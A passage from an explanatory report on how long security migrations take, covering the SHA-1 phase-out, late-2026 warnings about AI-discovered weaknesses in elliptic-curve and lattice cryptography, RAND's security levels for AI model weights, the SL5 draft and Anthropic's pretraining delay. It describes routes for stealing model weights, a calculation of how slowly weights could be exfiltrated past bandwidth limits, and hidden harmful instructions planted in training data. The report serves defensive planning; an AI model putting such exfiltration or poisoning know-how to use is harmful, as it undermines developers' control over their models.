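| September 2014 | Google announces that Chrome will warn visitors about many SHA-1 certificates | 9½ years |
| January 2016 | Certification authorities must stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for public websites | 11 years |
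| January 2017 | Chrome stops accepting them | 12 years |
| February 2017 | Researchers publish the first real pair of files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint | 12 years |
| End of 2030 | NIST's date for ending all remaining uses | almost 26 years |

Most website certificates still used SHA-1 in 2014, although its replacement, SHA-2, had been a US standard since 2002. Website owners had little reason to switch first, because they would have lost visitors whose older computers couldn't read SHA-2 certificates. Once Google threatened to show visitors warnings about SHA-1 certificates, the rest of the removal took 28 months.

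Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates about a month before the first public SHA-1 collision. The safety margin was a little better than a month, because forging a certificate requires a harder kind of collision, which researchers first published in 2020. An intelligence agency might have managed it earlier. Old devices remained a problem throughout the migration. In 2016 the payment company Worldpay still had thousands of card terminals that couldn't handle SHA-2, the replacement for SHA-1, so Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, let it obtain a few more SHA-1 certificates after the cut-off.

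Post-quantum signatures could take longer than twelve years to adopt, because SHA-2 was a much simpler replacement. SHA-2 hardly changed the size of a certificate, while IETF's *PQC for Engineers* (2024) warns that post-quantum algorithms may require engineers to redesign whole protocols. But websites are much better prepared to change certificates than they were in 2005. Many now renew them automatically every few months, and browser makers have learned that a public deadline works.

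### Crypto-agility in practice

Crypto-agility starts with an inventory. Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) describes CryptoLabe, an AI tool that searches the company's code for cryptography and shows what depends on it. Most organisations need to search more than their code. trackr.live lists what an ordinary inventory misses, including cryptography inside purchased appliances, firmware signatures that must remain verifiable after 2035, and the method two machines actually use when they connect, which may differ from the one in their settings.

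Systems also need to be able to choose between algorithms. A browser can do this with every connection, which is how hybrids spread without breaking websites, but a controller can't if its maker built only one algorithm into its chip. When two machines support several algorithms, an attacker may trick them into using the weakest one they share, so administrators have to remove old algorithms once they no longer need them.

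A website that does nothing can keep an old algorithm only until its certificate expires. When Google began to phase out SHA-1, a certificate could last five years. The limit for public websites fell to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, according to Encryption Consulting. If every certificate authority changed its algorithm on the same day in 2030, the last old certificate would expire within seven weeks.

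In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Google announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject website certificates issued under an authority that signs with a key on P-256, a very common 256-bit elliptic curve. This gives authorities 102 days to move to a larger curve or to RSA. Neither would resist a quantum computer, and Google treats the change as an interim step.

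The rule affects about 23% of all unexpired web certificates, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026). Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline, so most websites will get a replacement at their normal renewal. Certificate authorities have less time, because a 90-day certificate issued after 15 December would still be valid on 15 March. To avoid early replacements, they have to start issuing from a different key within 12 days of the announcement.

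This is easier for an authority that already has a second chain of keys and has practised using it. DigiCert has 53 intermediate keys on larger curves and only 11 on P-256, so it can move customers to keys already in service. Google's authority, which accounts for about two thirds of the affected certificates, has nine elliptic-curve intermediates, all on P-256, so it must set up a new chain or issue under RSA.

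Hurst, who founded that authority, says the choice made sense at the time. Everyone expected a quantum computer to break the larger curve along with P-256, and P-256 made websites faster. The decision relied on a forecast of one particular attack. A spare chain would have taken little to set up and would have been useful whatever the reason for leaving P-256.

### Different migration times within one company

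The manufacturer in the earlier example gave itself five years to replace key establishment everywhere, but each of its systems would have its own y. If its public website is behind Cloudflare, visitors with recent browsers already have hybrid protection without any work by the manufacturer. The connection from Cloudflare to its own server may need only a software update. The equipment that carries its designs between factories could take a few years if the supplier still has to write and test an update. Factory-floor controllers with a fixed signing key will need replacing, which might take 15 years at the normal pace.

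An average of these times would be useless for planning. The manufacturer should still secure the design link first, and can put a quantum-safe tunnel around it if the supplier is slow. It should also stop buying controllers with old fixed keys, since each new one starts another 15-year wait.

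## The December 2026 warnings about AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

When Google announced on 3 December 2026 that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256 keys, it gave no reason. The likely reason is a discovery that remains secret. The day before, US agencies had revealed that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but didn't name the affected methods. Two days before that, Anthropic had published research on the lattices behind the new standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that people are treating the two findings as one.

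Anthropic's public result concerns the new cryptography, and exploiting the result would take a quantum computer far beyond any on a manufacturer's roadmap. The secret discoveries seem to concern the old cryptography, and an attacker could probably use them on ordinary computers.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find its results, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). On 16 November it sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November, the same day the papers came out.

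ML-KEM and ML-DSA use module lattices, a kind of structured lattice. A computer stores a lattice as a table of numbers. In an unstructured lattice, a block of 256 rows and 256 columns holds 65,536 independent numbers, but in a module lattice, 256 numbers determine the whole block, because each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place and with a sign changed. This repetition keeps keys short and calculations fast. The degree, n, is the width of a block, and the rank, k, is the number of blocks along a side. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, has rank two, and ML-KEM-1024 has rank four.

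The regular pattern might also help an attacker. Until now this was mostly a theoretical worry, because, as Ryan explains, the most practical attacks ignore the pattern and treat the lattice as if it had none. Anthropic's algorithm exploits it. The algorithm runs on a quantum computer in "quasi-polynomial" time, which means that the work grows faster than any polynomial in n but much more slowly than an exponential. Simplified formulas show the difference:

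| Degree n | Polynomial, n³ | Quasi-polynomial, n to the power log₂ n | Exponential, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

Raising the degree from 256 to 1,024 multiplies the work of the exponential attack by 2⁷⁶⁸ but that of the new quasi-polynomial attack by only 2³⁶, so the new attack's advantage grows with the degree.

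The first row makes the attack look far better than it is, because the simplified formula leaves out the rank, k. In the full formula, the exponent includes a factor that grows with k. If that factor were 20, a figure invented for illustration, the new attack would take 2¹²⁸⁰ steps at n = 256, far more than the exponential attack. The degree of these lattices is always a power of two, and the new attack would be faster only at n = 4,096 and above.

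CIRG used AI models to make the attack more efficient and to help estimate how many quantum operations it would actually need. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. By comparison, guessing an AES-128 key takes at most 2¹²⁸ tries.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep the degree n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, so stronger versions get no closer to the sizes where the new attack would have an advantage. FN-DSA, another lattice-based signature method that NIST is standardising, uses degrees of 512 or 1,024, which Ryan also considers far too small for the attack.

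The result still matters because it shows that attackers can make some use of the pattern. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and doesn't know whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. It also mentions a separate recent attack on structured lattices that runs on ordinary computers and takes only slightly less than exponential time. That attack builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

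*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run. However, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure.

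CIRG recommends continuing the migration. A delay would prolong the use of elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break in roughly 70 million operations, or about 2²⁶. It advises organisations to choose the highest security level each application can support. For ML-KEM this adds little overhead, since the public key of ML-KEM-1024 is only 384 bytes longer than that of the version browsers use. The group also encourages combining methods that rely on different mathematics, and building systems that can change methods quickly. It wants NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key cryptography, even if they are less efficient. The only key-establishment method in NIST's first three standards, ML-KEM, relies on lattices.

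Ryan advises organisations that already use ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now. Someone rushing to change keys or settings could expose data by mistake, which Ryan thinks is a greater danger than the attack.

### The warnings of 2 and 3 December

On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. According to Otto, the NSA's advisory asks them to list the public-key algorithms they use, modernise their certificate systems, move to TLS 1.3 and decide what to do about equipment that can't be updated.

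The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement for a wider audience. They wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some of the cryptography in use. (The documents use "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) After consulting the companies, the agencies concluded that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

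The NSA, however, described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat" in its own press release. The two descriptions are compatible, because an attack that is very expensive to run would immediately threaten a few valuable targets and could threaten many more if somebody made it cheaper. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

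Eight companies backed the agencies within hours: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Their two-sentence statement, published in full in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), supports moving to NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible and gives no details of the discoveries. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said a little more on social media. ABC News quotes him: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." Soghoian adds that Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

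The British position was calmer. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), urged organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology to speed up, but still recommended "a measured approach" for most users and systems. The NCSC kept the timetable it had published in 2025.

NIST (2026) published a short statement late on 3 December. By Soghoian's account, it remains confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research, but wants organisations to accelerate aggressively. It will also soon bring forward its dates for withdrawing the old algorithms. NIST had announced the final version of those dates, the end of 2030 and the end of 2035, only 37 days earlier.

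Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, wrote that people were reading too much into the advisories, and called the migration a strategic priority but not a tactical emergency. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still wanted businesses to move quickly. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advises ordinary users to keep their software up to date.

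### The dispute over 256-bit elliptic curves

The agencies named no algorithm, so outsiders tried to infer which ones were affected from the NSA's technical advice. Valsorda (2026) concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", though he says he drafted the post in a hurry. His conclusion would cover P-256 and Curve25519, the curve used in X25519.

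He thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm wouldn't be a significant threat without great progress towards building a quantum computer, and the NSA mentions no such progress. He then looks at which algorithms the NSA wants operators to search for and which it accepts as a stopgap. Each of these clues also has a less alarming explanation.

| Clue in the NSA's advisory | If 256-bit curves are weak | If nothing has changed |
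|---|---|---|
| Operators should look for curves other than P-384 and P-521, which are larger | The NSA is warning about P-256 and Curve25519 without naming them | The NSA's previous list of approved algorithms, CNSA 1.0, already left them out |
| Operators should look for pairing-based cryptography, which relies on special elliptic curves | These curves mostly offer attackers a target of about 256 bits too | The NSA has not approved this method either |
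| Operators may keep 2,048-bit RSA keys in some old systems | The NSA now trusts RSA-2048 more than P-256 | Some old systems can't use anything stronger |

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, draws a less confident conclusion from the same list. The NSA had long recommended P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would expect to see them in the advisory with or without a new attack. He suspects the NSA wants people to hurry simply because AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows from experience how slowly it changes its own systems. In 2008 it gave agencies until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address system. Almost 17 years after that deadline, NIST can still find federal domains without signatures.

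Hurst's explanation covers most of the list but not the treatment of RSA. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), by a security developer who stresses that he is not a cryptographer, describes the puzzle. CNSA 1.0 excludes both P-256 and RSA-2048, yet the NSA tells operators to look for P-256 and lets them keep RSA-2048 where necessary. This seems backwards, because the usual estimates give P-256 a strength of 128 bits and RSA-2048 only 112. If P-256 is now the weaker of the two, someone has cut the work of breaking it by a factor of more than 2¹⁶, or about 65,000. Garrett also allows for an innocent explanation, in which some old software supports nothing better than RSA-2048, while the NSA knows of none that supports P-256 but not P-384.

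An attack on P-256 could leave P-384 usable for a while. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method reduced the strength of every curve by three eighths. P-256 would fall from 128 bits of security to 80, which a rich state might be able to break. P-384 would fall from 192 bits to 120 and still be stronger than RSA-2048.

Google's announcement on 3 December made Valsorda's reading more likely. The company recommended certificate authorities that comply with CNSA 1.0, and linked that term to the NSA's new advisory. Hurst noted the next day that most of the work falls on Google's own certificate authority, at a time of year when many companies avoid changing their systems. He wrote that Chrome's rule "backs Filippo [Valsorda]", but that nobody had said what the advance was.

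Mozilla also announced that it would move away from P-256. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) quotes Mozilla's cryptographers Dennis Jackson and John Schanck, who say that nobody told Mozilla what the discoveries are. They assume there has been a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key method with ordinary computers. They think this could allow well-equipped states to pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. Since they were working from the same public hints as everyone else, their view adds expert judgement but no independent confirmation.

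The most direct claim comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who, according to Soghoian, added a note to his blog saying that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He also warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may apply it to any attack that needs less computation than expected, even if the attack is still impractical.

The evidence is therefore the NSA's wording, an expensive decision by a company that may know more than it has said, and one anonymous source. Together they make a weakness in P-256 probable but don't prove it. The case against Curve25519 is weaker, because Chrome's new rule doesn't apply to it and Google still recommends a hybrid that contains X25519.

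The severity of the possible weakness is even less clear. Garrett notes that Chrome rejects 1,024-bit RSA keys but will keep accepting P-256 keys that belong to individual websites, and guesses that P-256 keys may still be harder to break than 1,024-bit RSA keys. But the exception may have another explanation, since an attacker who breaks one website's key can impersonate only that website, while one who breaks a certificate authority's key can impersonate any website.

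Valsorda and Hurst would both protect long-lived secrets with hybrid key establishment now, and both think signatures have become more urgent. An attacker who could forge signatures on ordinary computers wouldn't have to wait for a quantum computer.

### Planning for an attack that nobody forecast

The main forecasts of z, the time to attack, covered only quantum computers. Few planners seem to have counted the risk of a mathematical breakthrough that would make an attack possible with ordinary computers. In the latest survey, the experts' lower average estimate of the chance of a quantum computer capable of the attack within ten years was 28%. If a planner had added an independent 10% chance of a mathematical breakthrough in the same period, the chance of at least one happening would have been about 35%.

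If a practical attack on 256-bit curves already exists, z is zero for anyone the attacker considers worth the expense. The exposure window for the manufacturer in the earlier examples would grow from seven years to 15, running from year −10 to year 5. The manufacturer would also lose its three spare years on signatures, and an attacker could forge them throughout the five-year migration. A foreign ministry should plan as if z is zero. An ordinary manufacturer probably has longer, because the first attacks may be too expensive to use on it.

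Planners also can no longer use a single z, the time until attackers can break the cryptography, for all the old public-key algorithms, because an attack on 256-bit curves could come years before one on P-384 or RSA. After such an attack, an organisation that has already listed the cryptography it uses can find the affected systems in an afternoon instead of searching for them under pressure.

Post-quantum migration work finished before the warning is still useful, even though the organisations that did it were preparing for a different attack. ML-KEM doesn't rely on elliptic curves, so the 73% of people's connections to Cloudflare that use the hybrid should stay secret even if somebody can break X25519 today. If the manufacturer had upgraded its design link four years ago, its window would have closed in year −4, after six years instead of 15. An emergency move from P-256 to P-384 is less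 useful, because a quantum computer would break both and the organisation would have to migrate again.

The replacement has become a little less certain too. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's haste because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Hybrids, which combine a lattice method with an elliptic-curve one, were supposed to cover this risk. Suppose the lattice half has a 5% chance of failing within ten years and the elliptic-curve half a 30% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 1.5%. If somebody has already broken the elliptic-curve half, the chance rises to 5%, the same as for ML-KEM alone, so the hybrid adds no protection. It is still far better than keeping the old method.

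The assumption that lattices and elliptic curves would fail independently is also weaker than it was. They rest on different mathematics, and for decades different specialists attacked them. AI companies can now use the same models to look for attacks on both. If a new model is much better at finding attacks, the chance of failure rises for both. This strengthens CIRG's case for standardising more kinds of cryptography, though a wider choice helps less if the same models are good at attacking every kind.

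Even so, not every system needs to be migrated urgently. Soghoian fears a migration as large as the Year 2000 repairs but without the years of planning and testing, and cites the recent network failure at the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example of what a bad change can do. A hospital replacing P-256 could break its own records system while trying to prevent an attack that may never come.

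The secrecy makes that choice harder. Garrett gives the example of security chips that hold a device's private key. Most chips more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256, and RSA is much slower at signing. He estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key inside the chip is still safer than a strong one on a disk. Garrett can't tell whether it does, because nobody has published the cost of the attack.

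Attackers may also have known about the weakness for years. Soghoian asks whether the NSA did, since it claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and acknowledges that only people with access to classified information can answer. Another country's intelligence service could also have found the attack and kept it secret. Planners should therefore treat the date of a public disclosure as the latest possible date for z, since the true date may be much earlier.

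Publishing the attack would help anyone who wants to use it, but the companies could publish more about their failures without that risk. CIRG asks AI labs to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. If several labs reported how much computing they had used on 3,072-bit RSA and that they had found no weakness, planners would have at least a rough basis for deciding how long to rely on it.

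## RAND's security levels and the time needed to reach them

Protecting model weights is also a migration, and the time it takes, y, depends on which attackers an AI company wants to stop. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five tiers and describes a matching security level for each. It gives no estimate of how many years any level takes to reach. Later plans for the highest level include a target date and identify which parts need to start earliest.

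### Five tiers of attacker

RAND calls the tiers operational capacities and defines them by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND follow-up, reprints the definitions.

| Tier | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
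| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

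An insider, such as a disgruntled researcher, usually has far less money and skill than a criminal group but already has access to the company's systems. RAND puts both in OC3 because stopping either takes a similar investment.

The budgets exclude whatever the attacker already owns. RAND points out that a state agency reuses its tools, so one more attack costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. States can also intercept communications networks and give their hackers legal cover.

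The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one works grows with the number of attempts. If attackers made 20 attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, it would be about 33%.

### The attack routes

RAND lists 38 ways attackers could reach a model's weights. They range from familiar methods, such as exploiting faulty software, stealing passwords and bribing an employee, to more exotic ones, such as getting a spy hired, tampering with equipment before delivery, reading data from the electromagnetic signals that computers give off and taking over the building by military force. RAND generally included a method only if it found evidence of real attacks, if several experts knew of secret attacks, or if most of those who commented thought the method was likely to emerge.

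The experts then scored how feasible each route would be for each tier of attacker if the target were an average technology company with basic security. They rated eight routes as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

Strong protection against one route does not make up for a gap in another. A company may have excellent software security and still lose its weights because someone left a second copy on a poorly guarded server. Distillation doesn't require the weights file, because the attacker trains another model on the first one's answers. The post-quantum migration is simpler in this respect, since replacing X25519 with a hybrid key exchange blocks a particular attack wherever the hybrid is used.

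The list is also incomplete. RAND assumes that states have unpublished methods, so it says its estimates may be too low. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 study of zero-days, software flaws still unknown to the maker. On average, 6.9 years passed between an attacker finding such a flaw and someone else publicly disclosing it. Like anyone who relied on P-256, AI companies may therefore face an attack that already exists in secret.

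### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

Each security level is meant to stop the attacker tier with the same number. SL1 and SL2 are mostly standard good practice, such as prompt software updates, strong login checks and keeping the weights on servers instead of laptops. The higher levels are easiest to compare by considering an engineer who wants to test a small change to the company's best model.

At SL2, little would stop this engineer from stealing the model, because the level isn't designed to protect against insiders. At SL3, the engineer can use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult, and a second person must approve sensitive actions. The company keeps the weights on dedicated machines, watches for unusual activity and pays an elite outside team to try to break in.

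At SL4, the company no longer trusts ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Engineers can't bring phones near the machines, and a physical device limits how much data can leave them. The chips use confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the computer can't read them. The company also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity.

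At SL5, all weights except copies in production use are stored on a network with no outside connection. Everyone who enters the room where they are stored is supervised. Engineers can't plug in outside devices to repair an important system that fails, even if customers are waiting.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one-in-five chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be one in 25 at SL3, one in 625 at SL4 and about one in 390,000 at SL5. Real layers are rarely this independent, since one administrator may control several of them.

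RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the limit on outgoing data. Some thought it extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. A rough calculation suggests both could be right about different uses. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, or about 17,000 words a second. A thief using the whole connection would need almost eight months to copy the file. But if the model serves a million people at once, at ten words a second each, the limit has to be at least 60 megabytes a second. A thief could then copy the file in about nine hours using the whole connection, or in 39 days using only 1% of it to avoid notice.

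In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve then, and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Serving customers at that level was particularly difficult. RAND recommended developing a device that could run a model without releasing its weights, much as existing hardware security modules use a secret key without revealing it.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5. The description of SL5 is therefore an informed proposal, and nobody has shown that a company following it would be safe.

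### Which parts take years

RAND says only that some of the higher-level measures "may require years to implement". It generally advises companies to complete one level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But a company that needs to move up several levels within a few years should find the slowest parts of the higher levels and start on them immediately.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, draft, March 2026) develops this idea by setting out the requirements that companies must plan years ahead. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The task force wants AI companies to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of putting it into effect within six months of deciding to.

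If those dates mean the end of each year, a company that started when the draft appeared would have between 2.75 and 3.75 years to prepare. This is the best available figure for y at SL5, but it is a target, since nobody has completed the work and measured how long it took.

The plan splits y into a long preparation and a short final step. A company that has prepared needs six months to reach SL5 once it decides that a model requires it. A company that hasn't prepared probably needs more than three years, and it can't avoid most of that time by hiring more people. Crypto-agility is similar, since an organisation does the slow work before it knows when it will need to change algorithms.

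| Part of SL5 | When the company must decide | Why it is hard to add later |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | While the manufacturer is designing the chip | The features take years to develop, and a finished chip can't gain new circuits |
| Shielded buildings | Before construction | Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier with shielding built in |
| Training location | Before choosing sites | Each group of machines with direct access to the weights must be in one building |
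| Staff vetting | Before giving people access | A company has to build a screening programme and may need government help |
| Suppliers | Before placing orders | Contracts must pass security rules down to subcontractors, and someone has to inspect the parts |

**Chips.** AI companies mostly depend on a manufacturer for these features and must request them before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection of data in memory depends partly on a separate processor, and manufacturers of commercial chips don't claim that their chips withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to smuggle data out. One alternative is to let a chip run only a small set of programs checked in advance. This avoids waiting for the manufacturer but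 makes the company's own systems more complicated.

The draft borrows its building requirements from the US rules for rooms in which officials handle classified intelligence. It requires two interlocking doors at entrances, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person, and generally forbids windows. Racks holding the most sensitive machines need shielding that reduces electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

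The rule about location could be the most expensive to discover late. Companies increasingly want to train a model across several data centres. Under the draft, the machines that hold the weights in one building can't connect directly over a network to those in another, and any large transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media. A company that has built two half-sized data centres in different cities might be unable to use both for one training run. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the rule could make such training impossible, and ask whether long-distance links can be made safe enough to relax it.

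The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. People with the most access go through interviews and repeat screening every 13 months, and two of them must be present whenever anyone is in the protected area. But a private company can't search the records a government can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough.

Some of the work has no reliable schedule. An attacker can hide harmful instructions or misleading examples in a company's training data, and nobody has a dependable way to detect them. The draft tells companies to isolate and screen all outside data, but says the known methods won't stop a sophisticated attacker without a research breakthrough.

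Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. A national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, which no company can provide, ranked first in importance. Confidential computing ranked fourth and a tamper-proof device for holding weights ranked eighth. The paper also calls for public money for measures that companies can't justify commercially. This is a good argument for subsidising SL5, since a theft by a foreign state could harm many people who aren't the company's customers or shareholders.

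These works agree partly because some of the same people wrote them. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, also co-wrote the follow-up and *AI Security Priorities*. Three of the co-authors on *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could bring Irregular more business. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias, but outside estimates of how long it takes to reach SL5 would still be valuable.

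### Protecting the ideas behind a model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's levels to algorithmic insights, meaning the unpublished techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief with enough chips, data and engineers could use a stolen training method to improve every model they build afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one model that can be used immediately.

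Model weights and the techniques used to build them need different protection. A company can lock a two-terabyte file of weights in one building, but a researcher can explain some valuable techniques in a conversation. Besides the attack routes that carry over from the study of weights, the follow-up lists six new ones, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and getting former employees to reveal information. Its main defence is to divide the knowledge so that no one person has all of it.

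This makes the top levels harder on staff. To protect its techniques at the equivalent of SL4, a company would restrict foreign travel, review what employees post on social media and allow remote work only from approved places. At the equivalent of SL5, it would ban remote work on the protected techniques and might house researchers on site. A company can choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its techniques, but a spy who can't steal the weights may then still learn how to build the next model.

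The report gives no schedule either, but it is more specific than its predecessor about what to start early. It advises companies that might need the equivalent of SL3 or higher within several years to begin preparing secure buildings, staff screening and supplier checks now. At the top level, construction and official approval of the buildings can take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list post-quantum encryption among the measures for SL4, so a company that follows their advice would have to complete both migrations in this comparison.

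### What companies and the EU have promised

Governments have set dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography, whereas AI companies' security policies have mostly required stronger protection once a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning it can do something more dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such policies in 2023. RAND found in 2024 that policies of this kind did not yet include concrete plans for security.

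The 2025 versions were more specific. In May, Anthropic introduced stronger protection with Claude Opus 4, aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's framework paired its capability thresholds with RAND's levels, and OpenAI's tied stronger security to a "High" rating for dangerous capabilities. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups.

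A capability threshold is more useful than a date in one respect, because nobody knows when a model will become dangerous enough to need SL4 or SL5. But it gives too little warning if the required protection takes years to build. Suppose a company promises SL5 for any model that can automate AI research, and a test in 2027 shows that its newest model can. Without preparation, the company would have to lock the model away until about 2030 or break its promise. To be credible, the promise also needs dates for the slow steps, such as ordering suitable chips.

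Outsiders can check very little of this. A company can't publish the details of its defences without helping attackers, and RAND's SL4 requires it to keep some of them secret even from most of its own staff. RAND's levels give companies and governments a common vocabulary, but RAND says they are not a compliance standard. *AI Security Priorities* ranks methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance and a specification for the most demanding break-in tests second in cost-effectiveness. The field still needs to develop both. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which shows interest but doesn't commit either company to following it.

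### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Amodei says Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The delay was mainly meant to give the company time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

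Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to projects that include alignment. Rojas adds that the delay doesn't affect the models already on sale.

In six weeks, a company can cut how many people have access to the weights, remove stray copies, tighten its monitoring and finish projects that were nearly done, but it can't design a chip or put up a shielded building. So the delay could help Anthropic complete measures at SL3 and some at SL4, but it hardly changes when the company could reach SL5.

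Delaying training provides a protection that cryptographers rarely have. A hospital can't stop creating medical records until its new encryption is ready, but an AI company can put off training its most valuable models until its security is strong enough to protect them, though the models it has already trained remain exposed.

Amodei wants governments to require something similar of everyone. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay proposes blocking the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. The essay also calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and for independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. They could check security claims that a company can't safely make public.

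### Whether companies should move faster

The dates in the SL5 draft suggest that companies are behind. Thiergart and colleagues focus mainly on a company close to fully automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Even if the task force meets its target, SL5 would become available in the same year as the models that need it most, or a year later. The draft also cites Amodei's view that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own, in which case SL5 would arrive even further behind those models. Attackers' tools are also getting better, so a company may have to keep improving its security just to stay at the same level.

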